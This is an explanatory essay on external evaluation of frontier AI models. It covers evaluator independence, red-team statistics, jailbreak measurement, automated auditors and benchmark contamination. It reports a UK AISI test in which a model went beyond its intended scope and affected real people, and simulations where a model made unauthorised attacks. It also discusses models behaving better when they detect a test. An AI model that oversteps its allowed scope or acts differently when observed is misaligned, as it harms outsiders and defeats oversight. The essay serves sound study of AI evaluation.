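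Reviews also differ in whether the evaluator may judge what the developer leaves out of the published report. For its March review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic also gave METR non-public material for the February report on automated research, but in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave that material out.

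Readers can learn more when an outsider sees the private version of a report. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

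"Not yet a factor of 2" could describe 1.2 or 1.97, and the public had no way to tell which was closer to the actual figure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

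### Tests by a government institute

UK AISI is a government body, so it does not need fees or donations from the industry it tests. It also builds its own test environments, which sometimes reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for.

In one test of hacking skill, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

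The failure occurred in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs are independent. That rate applies to this challenge and is weak evidence about ordinary use. The institute published its account on August 4. In October Anthropic published an analysis of the nine runs alongside a further report from the institute, so readers could compare two accounts of the same failure. The test also harmed outsiders, and the institute no longer enables internet access by default.

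The UK AI Security Institute tested two OpenAI models on the hardest simulated company network it had built. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), it reported that both models took over the network unaided in every run that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

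The institute chose the target and published the result along with the test's weaknesses. No defenders were active, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, so the test doesn't establish that either model could break in from the planned starting point. The success rate also covers only completed runs, so its meaning depends on how many runs stopped early and why. Still, the institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyberattacks. This evidence was more valuable than results from another in-house suite because OpenAI did not help design the network.

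Even so, the institute needed OpenAI's cooperation to test the models with their safeguards off. Public funding makes an evaluator financially independent of the developer, but the evaluator still depends on the developer for access to the models.

### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic's second embedded evaluator is Accenture, a consulting firm. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will evaluate models, attack them and test their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this work. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said pooled or government funding would be better. There is no settled system for either yet, and there are no standards for what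 embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

Anthropic says that evaluators should have expertise and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture can make a fair case that it is financially independent. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be only about 0.3% of that. Its subsidiary Faculty may depend on the contract far more than Accenture does.

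But Accenture also sells services built on Claude. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would learn to use Claude and the two companies would jointly fund a centre to design new products with it. If Faculty found a serious problem in Claude, that would be bad for other parts of Accenture.

METR takes no cash from Anthropic, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not a meaningful check on the company. Gyges begins with METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would generally treat someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit as having a conflict of interest.

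Gyges thinks METR's funding is less separate from AI companies than it looks. METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which would cost a customer a great deal. Gyges also traces a $10 million grant that METR received through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, had paid for that programme, and its main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the RAND money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

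METR is also much smaller than Anthropic, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors angers Gyges most, and Gyges accuses him of lying to sabotage regulation. The evidence in the post concerns conflicts of interest, though, and doesn't establish anyone's motives.

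The staffing complaint still holds. Two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on a single question about Anthropic's research. METR may be able to hire more people, though. On August 14 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. On authority, METR has said that it never meant to claim to have audited anyone or to provide meaningful oversight. That is an honest answer, but in giving it METR concedes Gyges's point about the bank supervisor.

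METR's best defence against the charge that it is lenient with friends is its record. It has publicly told Anthropic that one risk report didn't support its conclusion and that another was far from adequate, and it has suggested that the company may have passed a warning threshold. Anthropic maintains that embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify and do not reduce it.

Cotra's more general answer is that if evaluators explain what evidence they used and how they analysed it, other scientists can tell which of them are competent and tough, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. She writes of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". She accepts that trade secrets will make full openness impossible. But her answer works only as far as the evidence is public, and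 Anthropic's redactions in November removed much of what a sceptic would need to check METR's judgement.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Other industries have had auditors for much longer, and one experiment tested the effect of changing who picks and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for some plants but not others.

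The experiment randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new audit system and left the rest under the existing one. Under the new system, auditors were assigned to plants at random instead of being chosen by them, and were paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Soon after the audits, independent technical teams measured the same pollutants again at a random sample of the plants to estimate how inaccurate the auditors' reports were. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy.

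The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, though there was no reason for honestly taken readings to do so. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit.

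The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the plant had neither chosen nor paid for the audit. That makes it hard to blame the old results on a few dishonest firms or bad instruments. In response, plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters.

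| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator | The plant | Random assignment | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | Outside funders, plus free tokens from Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who checks the evaluator's work | No routine repeat measurements | Independent teams, on a random sample | Readers, where the evidence is public | No settled arrangement |

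Accenture's formal position is close to that of a Gujarat auditor under the old system. This doesn't mean that Accenture will fake its results, since it has a global reputation to lose, while Gujarat's auditors were small firms competing for cheap routine work. But the experiment is strong evidence that this arrangement can lead people to report falsely when they would report honestly under a different one.

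The Gujarat study is weaker evidence about which part of the new system produced the effect, because the auditors got random assignment, central pay and repeat measurements together. METR has something close to central pay, since most of its money comes from sources other than the developers it evaluates, but the study doesn't show how much that helps on its own.

Random assignment would be hard to copy because it requires a pool of interchangeable evaluators, and very few organisations can assess a frontier model. Central payment is easier to copy. Developers could pay a levy into a fund that a government or an independent board controls.

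Repeat measurements would suit ordinary test suites well. A second evaluator could rerun a random tenth of the first one's cases on the same model snapshot and compare the grades. The developer would have to keep that snapshot available after newer versions replaced it, which Charnock and colleagues also recommend so that others can repeat the tests. But repeat measurements won't help much with broad judgements, such as how fast Anthropic is speeding up, because two teams might reach different answers without either having cheated.

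The plants' auditors also measured a fixed list of pollutants. They had no cases to choose, so the experiment is evidence about honest reporting but not about whether outsiders choose better cases.

### Whether developers act on what outsiders find

An independent evaluation can be correct and still change nothing. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public signs that companies respond to outside evaluations. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in them.

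Most of these didn't call for any action. The researchers classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met stricter criteria for significant risk, which the researchers had set in advance. They found no specific and proportionate response from the company for 154 of the 179, or 86%.

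The result depends heavily on what counts as a response. The company had to make a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It also had to document the change publicly and explicitly credit the finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem therefore counts as not having responded.

SecureBio's discovery about GPT-6.2 Astra shows how this could happen. OpenAI fixed the refusals within about a week. But if SecureBio's report had fallen within the study's period, and OpenAI had not publicly described the fix and credited SecureBio, the researchers would have had to record no response. If companies had silently fixed half of the 154, the public record would look the same, but the true share without a response would be 43%.

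The figure could also make the companies look better than they are, because a documented fix counts even if it later fails. The study couldn't include findings that evaluators share with a company privately and never publish. Companies may well act on many of those, since the evaluators are already working with their staff. Some published findings concern models that the company had already replaced, and it may have had little reason to fix them.

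The 86% is the share of warnings for which an outsider can't tell whether anyone did anything, not the share that companies ignored. This is a serious problem, because a developer that ignores every finding looks the same from outside as one that fixes them all without saying so. A developer could easily clear this up by publishing a list of the findings it received and what it did about each.

Governments did little better. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one led to binding action. In food, medicines, energy, transport and finance, oversight bodies have formal procedures for getting access, demanding a fix and checking that it worked. The researchers think similar procedures would make AI companies respond more consistently.

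### What the rules require

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks. They find and appoint the evaluators themselves. They can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found no one qualified. A failed search doesn't prevent release, but the company must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

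Under the Code, companies should also give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code doesn't define "appropriate", except to note that it may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching these three phrases to levels of access. A minor update to an existing model would call for black-box access and little information, a large jump in abilities for grey-box access and substantial information, and a step change for white-box access and comprehensive information. They expect these standards to change over time.

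American state law mainly requires disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, and those that do can still choose which ones.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The September text gave no dates, but the companies accepted deadlines in December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum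 internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

Each company hires its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. The companies have promised to sign contracts by the end of the month, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Anthropic's criteria of expertise and independence go further than that promise, but Anthropic decides who meets them. It can name two auditors that have already started, METR and Accenture. A company that hasn't chosen yet can still look for the evaluator with the most lenient record.

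## Cases found by adversarial red teams

A red team picks each input based on the model's last answer, rather than from a fixed list, and stops when the model fails or time runs out. An auditor who uses a fixed list can report only on the cases in it.

Red teams can't write their cases in advance, because each attempt depends on the model's answers to earlier ones. Their success rate depends on how soon they notice a weakness and how long they keep working on it. If 30 of a team's 200 attempts succeed, 15% is therefore not the failure rate for any group of users. *CART* (2026) compares a program that searches in this way with replaying the fixed cases it started from. The search usually produced a higher failure rate. It also spent most of its tests on weaknesses that kept yielding new failures, so the share of tests spent on a weakness doesn't measure how common it is in real use.

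When a team saves its successful attacks and replays them on other models, the attacks become an ordinary test suite, biased against the models they were built to defeat. OpenAI has such a suite of jailbreaks, inputs designed to get a model past its refusals, which attacker programs wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. In one biology category, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the attacks and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. For cyberattacks the figures were 59% and 91.5%, which OpenAI cited in a post about Astra's safeguards. OpenAI explains in the system card that the older models were bound to score low on prompts built to break them. Some of the gap therefore comes from how OpenAI built the suite, and attacks built to defeat Astra would make Astra look worse. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which is a good check on whether Astra had merely learned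 to resist familiar attackers but doesn't remove the bias against Sol.

### Scope, time, skill and access

A red team's results depend heavily on what the team has to work with. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), Xander Davies of UK AISI used the time his team needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, as a rough measure of a model's resistance to attack. The team had broken every model it tried, but the time needed rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. On one model, a jailbreak took about five hours to find for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

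If the developer of that last model had hired the same experts but limited them to biology and given them four hours, the experts would probably have found nothing. The developer could then have truthfully announced that leading experts found no jailbreak, even though those experts could break the model in ten minutes on other topics.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that changing the kind of risk named in a red team's written instructions shifted the results about as much as changing the model under test. A team may therefore find few problems in an area partly because nobody told it to look there.

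Greater access makes failures easier to find, so finding none is stronger evidence of safety when the red team had more access. OpenAI's own red-teamers could read Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and the policies its safeguards enforce. The outside firms that OpenAI hired could see which safeguard had blocked an attempt, which ordinary users can't see.

The developer also controls which version the team attacks. UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, but OpenAI had supplied those requests, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, and The Decoder reports that UK AISI could not verify the final configuration. The earlier test does not show whether those updates worked.

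### One failure, or none

A red team either finds failures that others can reproduce or finds nothing. One reproduced failure shows that the model, in that configuration, can fail in that way. A thousand later runs without that failure would suggest that it is rare, but they couldn't show that it is impossible.

People can still disagree about whether a reported jailbreak counts. SecurityWeek reported that someone claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after Anthropic launched it in June 2026, and that Anthropic disputed the claim. Anthropic later wrote that the field has no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, and proposed a draft scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily an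 attacker could find it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Scoring jailbreaks this way is sensible, but it lets a company accept that a red team broke its model and still call the result unimportant. Anthropic's draft limits the company's discretion by allowing it to raise the calculated score but never lower it.

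A red team's report that it found no failures is much harder to interpret than a report of one it found. OpenAI reports that four private firms found no qualifying jailbreak in Astra. A qualifying jailbreak had to produce help that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model able to do the work. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the firms spent or how many attacks they tried, so readers can't tell how thorough the search was.

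OpenAI reports some of the effort behind its automated searches. One part of the work on Astra took about 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on a standard AI chip), compared with the more than 700,000 reported for GPT-5.6. OpenAI describes the newer Astra figure as partial and says its attackers have become more efficient, so the lower number doesn't mean that it tested Astra less. This makes GPU-hours a poor measure of effort. They show how much computing a search used, but readers need to know how likely the search was to find a flaw if there was one.

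OpenAI's internal searches also found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software exploits, and the company added protections against them. This is compatible with the firms' clean result, because the internal team had more access and the firms may have tested a later version. Still, a reader who saw only the firms' result would have had a more favorable impression of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against concluding that a risk is low because a red team didn't find it, particularly when the team had limited access or resources.

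### How much a clean result should change your mind

The rule of three gives the highest failure rate compatible with a clean run. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, instead asks how far a clean run should shift someone's belief that a model is safe.

Kaur starts with a fixed suite of *n* prompts and two possibilities. Either the model is unsafe and fails at rate *p*, or it is acceptable and fails at half that rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is the chance of seeing one from the unsafe model, divided by the chance of seeing one from the acceptable model:

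Λ₀ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 would mean that the result is no evidence. With clean answers to 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used public suite, and *p* = 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the model was unsafe should lower that estimate only to about 44%.

If the model fails exactly once, the ratio is

Λ₁ = 2 × [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ⁻¹

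The 2 appears because the unsafe model is twice as likely to fail on any given prompt. At the same settings, the likelihood ratio is 1.54, which raises a 50% belief that the model is unsafe to about 61%, so the single failure is stronger evidence than the clean run.

The two results carry equal evidence when their logarithms are the same size. For small *p*, the logarithm of Λ₀ is about −*np*/2 and that of Λ₁ is about ln 2 − *np*/2. Setting *np*/2 equal to ln 2 − *np*/2 gives

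*p* = ln 2 / *n*

For 520 prompts, a single failure and a clean run carry equal evidence when the failure rate is about 1.3 in 1,000. Below this rate the failure counts for more, and at 1 in 10,000 it carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean run. Kaur defends benchmarks against critics who call them worthless by pointing out that the clean run counts for more at higher rates, carrying 1.4 times the evidence of one failure at a rate of 1%.

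That comparison is less impressive than it sounds. An unsafe model that fails on 1% of prompts would fail about five times in 520, so a single failure is also evidence that the model is safe, as Kaur's formula implies. A clean run is just stronger evidence of the same thing. One failure is evidence of danger only if an unsafe model's failure rate is below about 2.7 in 1,000. A clean run outweighs that evidence only if the rate is also above about 1.3 in 1,000, which leaves a narrow range.

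Kaur's sample sizes are more useful. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. A test with no unsafe responses must then shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts if the unsafe rate is 1%, but 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight public suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. For rare and catastrophic failures, adding more fixed prompts is usually impractical.

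### Telling unsafe models from safe ones

A good red team can do better because it searches for rare failures rather than waiting for them to turn up by chance. Kaur extends the formula by replacing the model's failure rate with the team's success rate. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one campaign finds a failure in an unsafe model and *q*₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model. A campaign that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of (1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀).

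The table gives three of Kaur's examples. One bit of evidence halves the odds that the model is unsafe, and two bits quarter them.

| Procedure | Trials | Chance of a failure per trial, unsafe model | Chance of a failure per trial, acceptable model | Evidence in a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | 520 prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.38 bits |
| Red team that separates the two well | 1 campaign | 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits |
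| Red team that separates them badly | 5 campaigns | 90% | 85% | 2.92 bits |

The red-team rates are illustrative. Kaur chose them to show how the formula behaves, and nobody measured them on a real team.

One clean campaign by the first red team cuts the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold. The fixed suite would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same. The second team is just as good at breaking unsafe models, but five of its clean campaigns provide less evidence than one of the first team's. It breaks nearly every model, safe or unsafe, so when it fails to break one, that is mostly luck. If it broke 90% of safe and unsafe models alike, a clean result would provide no evidence of safety.

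If experts with enough time can break every model, a break by a team as strong as Davies's hardly distinguishes one model from another. The time the break took is more informative. His team broke one of its two models in 10 minutes and the other in seven hours, so a one-hour limit would have separated them. The team would probably have broken both under a ten-hour limit and neither under a five-minute limit. A time limit can make a red-team exercise more informative, provided that someone chooses it for that purpose and reports it.

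To measure *q*₁, a developer can have the same team test a model it knows is unsafe. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams catch them. Measuring *q*₀ is harder because somebody first has to establish that a model is acceptable. Even an upper limit on *q*₀ is useful, since it gives a cautious estimate of how much evidence the clean result provides.

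All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent, but prompts written from the same template are not. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

Red teamers deliberately base each message on the model's last answer, so an expert who sends a hundred messages this way has run only one independent trial. A second trial needs a different operator, or a program with a new random seed, to start again without the first one's notes. By this count, OpenAI's four firms provided four trials, or somewhat more if any of them ran separate campaigns. The firms have also tested OpenAI's models over several launches, which should make them more skilled but may also have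 led them to look for problems in the same places.

Evaluation awareness can also violate the assumption. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, every campaign may fail to find problems for the same reason, and more campaigns won't help.

Companies have rarely published the figures needed for these corrections. In a preliminary review of nine reports that AI developers published between 2023 and 2025, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both failures and tests. None of the reports gave the correlation between tests.

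### Why success rates rarely compare

Red teams often summarise their work as an attack success rate. This is often the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack worked, not the share of all attacks that worked, as the name might imply. It therefore rises with the number of attacks tried per request.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) discuss an earlier study of a Llama 2 model that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a rival. The study judged its own method by the most harmful-looking of 392 answers to each request, but judged the rival by a single answer. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival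 on the old one.

They also sent unaltered requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests produced at least one answer graded as harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88% on that model with about as many tries. The graders differed, so the five-point gap means little, but much of the apparent power of a sophisticated attack may come from repeated tries.

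The grader can distort a comparison even when the number of tries is equal. If *α* is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real failures the grader catches) × *α* + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − *α*)

When two models both fail half the time, a grader that is right 80% of the time on each can still make one look much safer. If the grader catches 90% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless answers, the measured failure rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless answers, the measured rate is 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report the grader's accuracy separately for each model.

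Real graders can disagree by far more than that. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attack methods on three small open models. One method succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a grader that only looked for stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% according to a language model that checked whether the answer was useful. For one of the three models, the researchers read the 50 final answers and found that 31 only restated the request. When they changed how many answers two methods could use and how one of them searched, the method that had led by 32 points trailed by 50. The models are old and weak, so these results are little guide to the safety of current ones, but the measurement problem doesn't depend on the model's age.

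Red teams sometimes use requests that a model could answer without clearly breaking the developer's policy. One study reported success rates above 80% on requests about political activities, which it said OpenAI prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests against the policy and judged that answering only one of them would clearly break it.

A fair comparison of two models needs the same requests, the same number of tries and a grader equally accurate on both. Replaying saved attacks makes it easy to match the requests and the number of tries. Gray Swan, a firm that runs attack contests, tested OpenAI's models on 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests, which used hidden instructions to try to hijack the model. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. But the latest contest took place in April, months before Astra's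 release, so the saved attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Astra.

Adaptive attackers can look for a model's weaknesses, but each model then faces different cases. OpenAI handles this reasonably well in the suite where a model has to withstand every attempt, by plotting the score against the number of attempts. Readers can then compare two models after the same number of attempts, which a single success rate doesn't allow.

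### Automated auditors

Programs now do much of this searching. Anthropic released Petri, one of the best-known, in October 2025 after trying it on 14 models. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to test. An auditor model turns it into a scenario, plays the user, simulates the results of any tool calls and adjusts to the target model's answers. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript against a written rubric.

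Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has now handed the tool to Meridian Labs, whose *Inspect Petri* describes the current version. That version was developed with UK AISI's red team and comes with more than 170 seeds. Evaluators can run many separate campaigns because the tool is easy to restart from scratch, but campaigns that share a seed will still resemble each other.

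People still make the most important choices when red teaming is automated. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) started with 181 seeds, dropped 32 as unsuitable and drew 50 of the rest at random to save money. It also limited the auditor to 30 turns and turned off rewinding. The reasons for these choices were good, but a developer could use the same steps to remove the seeds on which its model does badly.

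An auditor can also miss what its seeds don't mention. *Distill to Detect* (2026) planted a hidden bias in several models. Petri's standard setup, which had 111 seeds and 38 scoring categories at the time, tended to miss the bias because its seeds and categories covered misaligned behaviour but not odd preferences. The researchers had to write new seeds and a new scoring method. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gave each type of failure its own seed and its own scale from 1 to 10, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge. If that model has a blind spot, it may neither look for a problem nor recognise one.

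Different auditors can also give the same model very different scores. *ANCHOR* (2026) introduces a tool that tests coding agents as they take real actions, whereas Petri simulates the actions. On a scale of harm and risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0 with Petri and 82.1 with ANCHOR. It still scored only 12.9 when Petri used ANCHOR's tasks and a stronger auditor model. ANCHOR's creators had an obvious interest in this result. Their tool also gave all the models similar scores, between 72.3 and 82.8, and none of them refused it. By Kaur's reasoning, an auditor that makes every model fail is good at proving that failures can happen but poor at telling a safer model from a more dangerous one.

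The choice of scenario can reverse a ranking. Astra looked far safer than Sol in OpenAI's test with the forbidden shortcut. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a test of a similar worry, that a model given a hacking exercise will attack targets outside it. The institute used Petri to simulate the exercises, with Astra's cyber classifiers off. Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than Sol in these simulations.

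## Sealed test sets and the leak of test material into training

Once a red team publishes its attacks, any developer can train a model to resist them, and a good score on those attacks is then weak evidence that the model will resist new ones. The same is true of every published test, because once its cases get into the training data, a good score may only mean that the model has seen them. Evaluators try to prevent this by sealing the test set, and they often keep it secret even after testing the model.

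### How test cases get into training

The simplest leak is a verbatim copy. Many test sets are on the web, and companies train their models on much of the web. A developer can search its training data for long strings of words that also appear in the test. Outsiders can't search the data, so they measure whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the exact wording of a question, or they hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used the fill-in method on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three filled in hidden parts of existing benchmarks much more often than hidden parts of newly generated problems. Some test authors also put a canary in their files, a unique string that a model could reproduce only if it had trained on those files.

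Searching training data for matching words misses paraphrased test questions. Evaluators can instead reword each question and check whether the model does better on the original wording. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested this check on small Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. The eight models trained on the original questions scored 18.7 percentage points higher on the original wording, after a correction for rewordings that make a question harder, and the check flagged six of them. It missed all eight models trained on the reworded questions, because they had memorised the rewordings that the check assumes are clean. Comparing scores on the rewordings with scores on newly written questions of the same kind exposed that leak too.

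A developer can also train on tasks that resemble the test without copying any of it. Searching the training data for test text won't find these tasks. The usual sign of such training is a score that drops when someone changes the test tasks slightly.

Finally, a secret test can leak when the evaluator runs it. Most leading models run only on the developer's servers, so the evaluator must send every prompt there. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that some developers promise not to store prompts, but evaluators have no clear way to verify this. The best an evaluator can do is hold some cases back. If a later model does much better on the cases already sent than on the ones held back, the sent cases probably leaked.

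### Fresh copies of old tests

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image-recognition models on the same two test sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of both sets using the same image sources and selection steps. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new version of ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower on the new version of CIFAR-10.

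Recht and colleagues concluded that scores dropped because their new images were slightly harder, not because the models had been fitted to the old ones. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have gained little on the new images. Instead, each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models barely changed. When the researchers used only the easiest images from their pool, scores returned almost exactly to their original levels.

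In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe GSM1k, a new set of problems modelled on GSM8k, the school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Human writers produced its 1,205 problems without help from any language model. The researchers first checked whether the two sets were equally hard. People given 15 minutes solved about four problems from either set. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% by chance. Two older models that couldn't have seen GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

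A difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain why the worst models scored 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. The Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every size, while the best models of the time hardly dropped. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's text also tended to drop more, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. A model could memorise some of the test and still be able to do the maths. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

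Xiao and Cheng found a similar pattern in 47 public models on four benchmarks. The models' rankings on the original and reworded questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Contamination changes a ranking only if some models have much more of it than others. In their simulation, half of the models had to gain about 16 points on half of the questions before the ranking changed noticeably. However, the 47 models are now old and came from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5.

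If every model's score is wrong by the same amount, the models' ranking is still correct. But a reader of a system card usually wants to know how often the model fails safety tests, and that number would still be wrong.

### Leaks in current models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent base models, which are trained to predict text but haven't yet been turned into assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers, though none of these questions were in the prompt. One output copied a typo, "examble". The researchers counted a case as leaked only if the full question, its options or context, and the reference answer all matched.

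They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked case as wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems reproduced | Average score | Average with leaked cases marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
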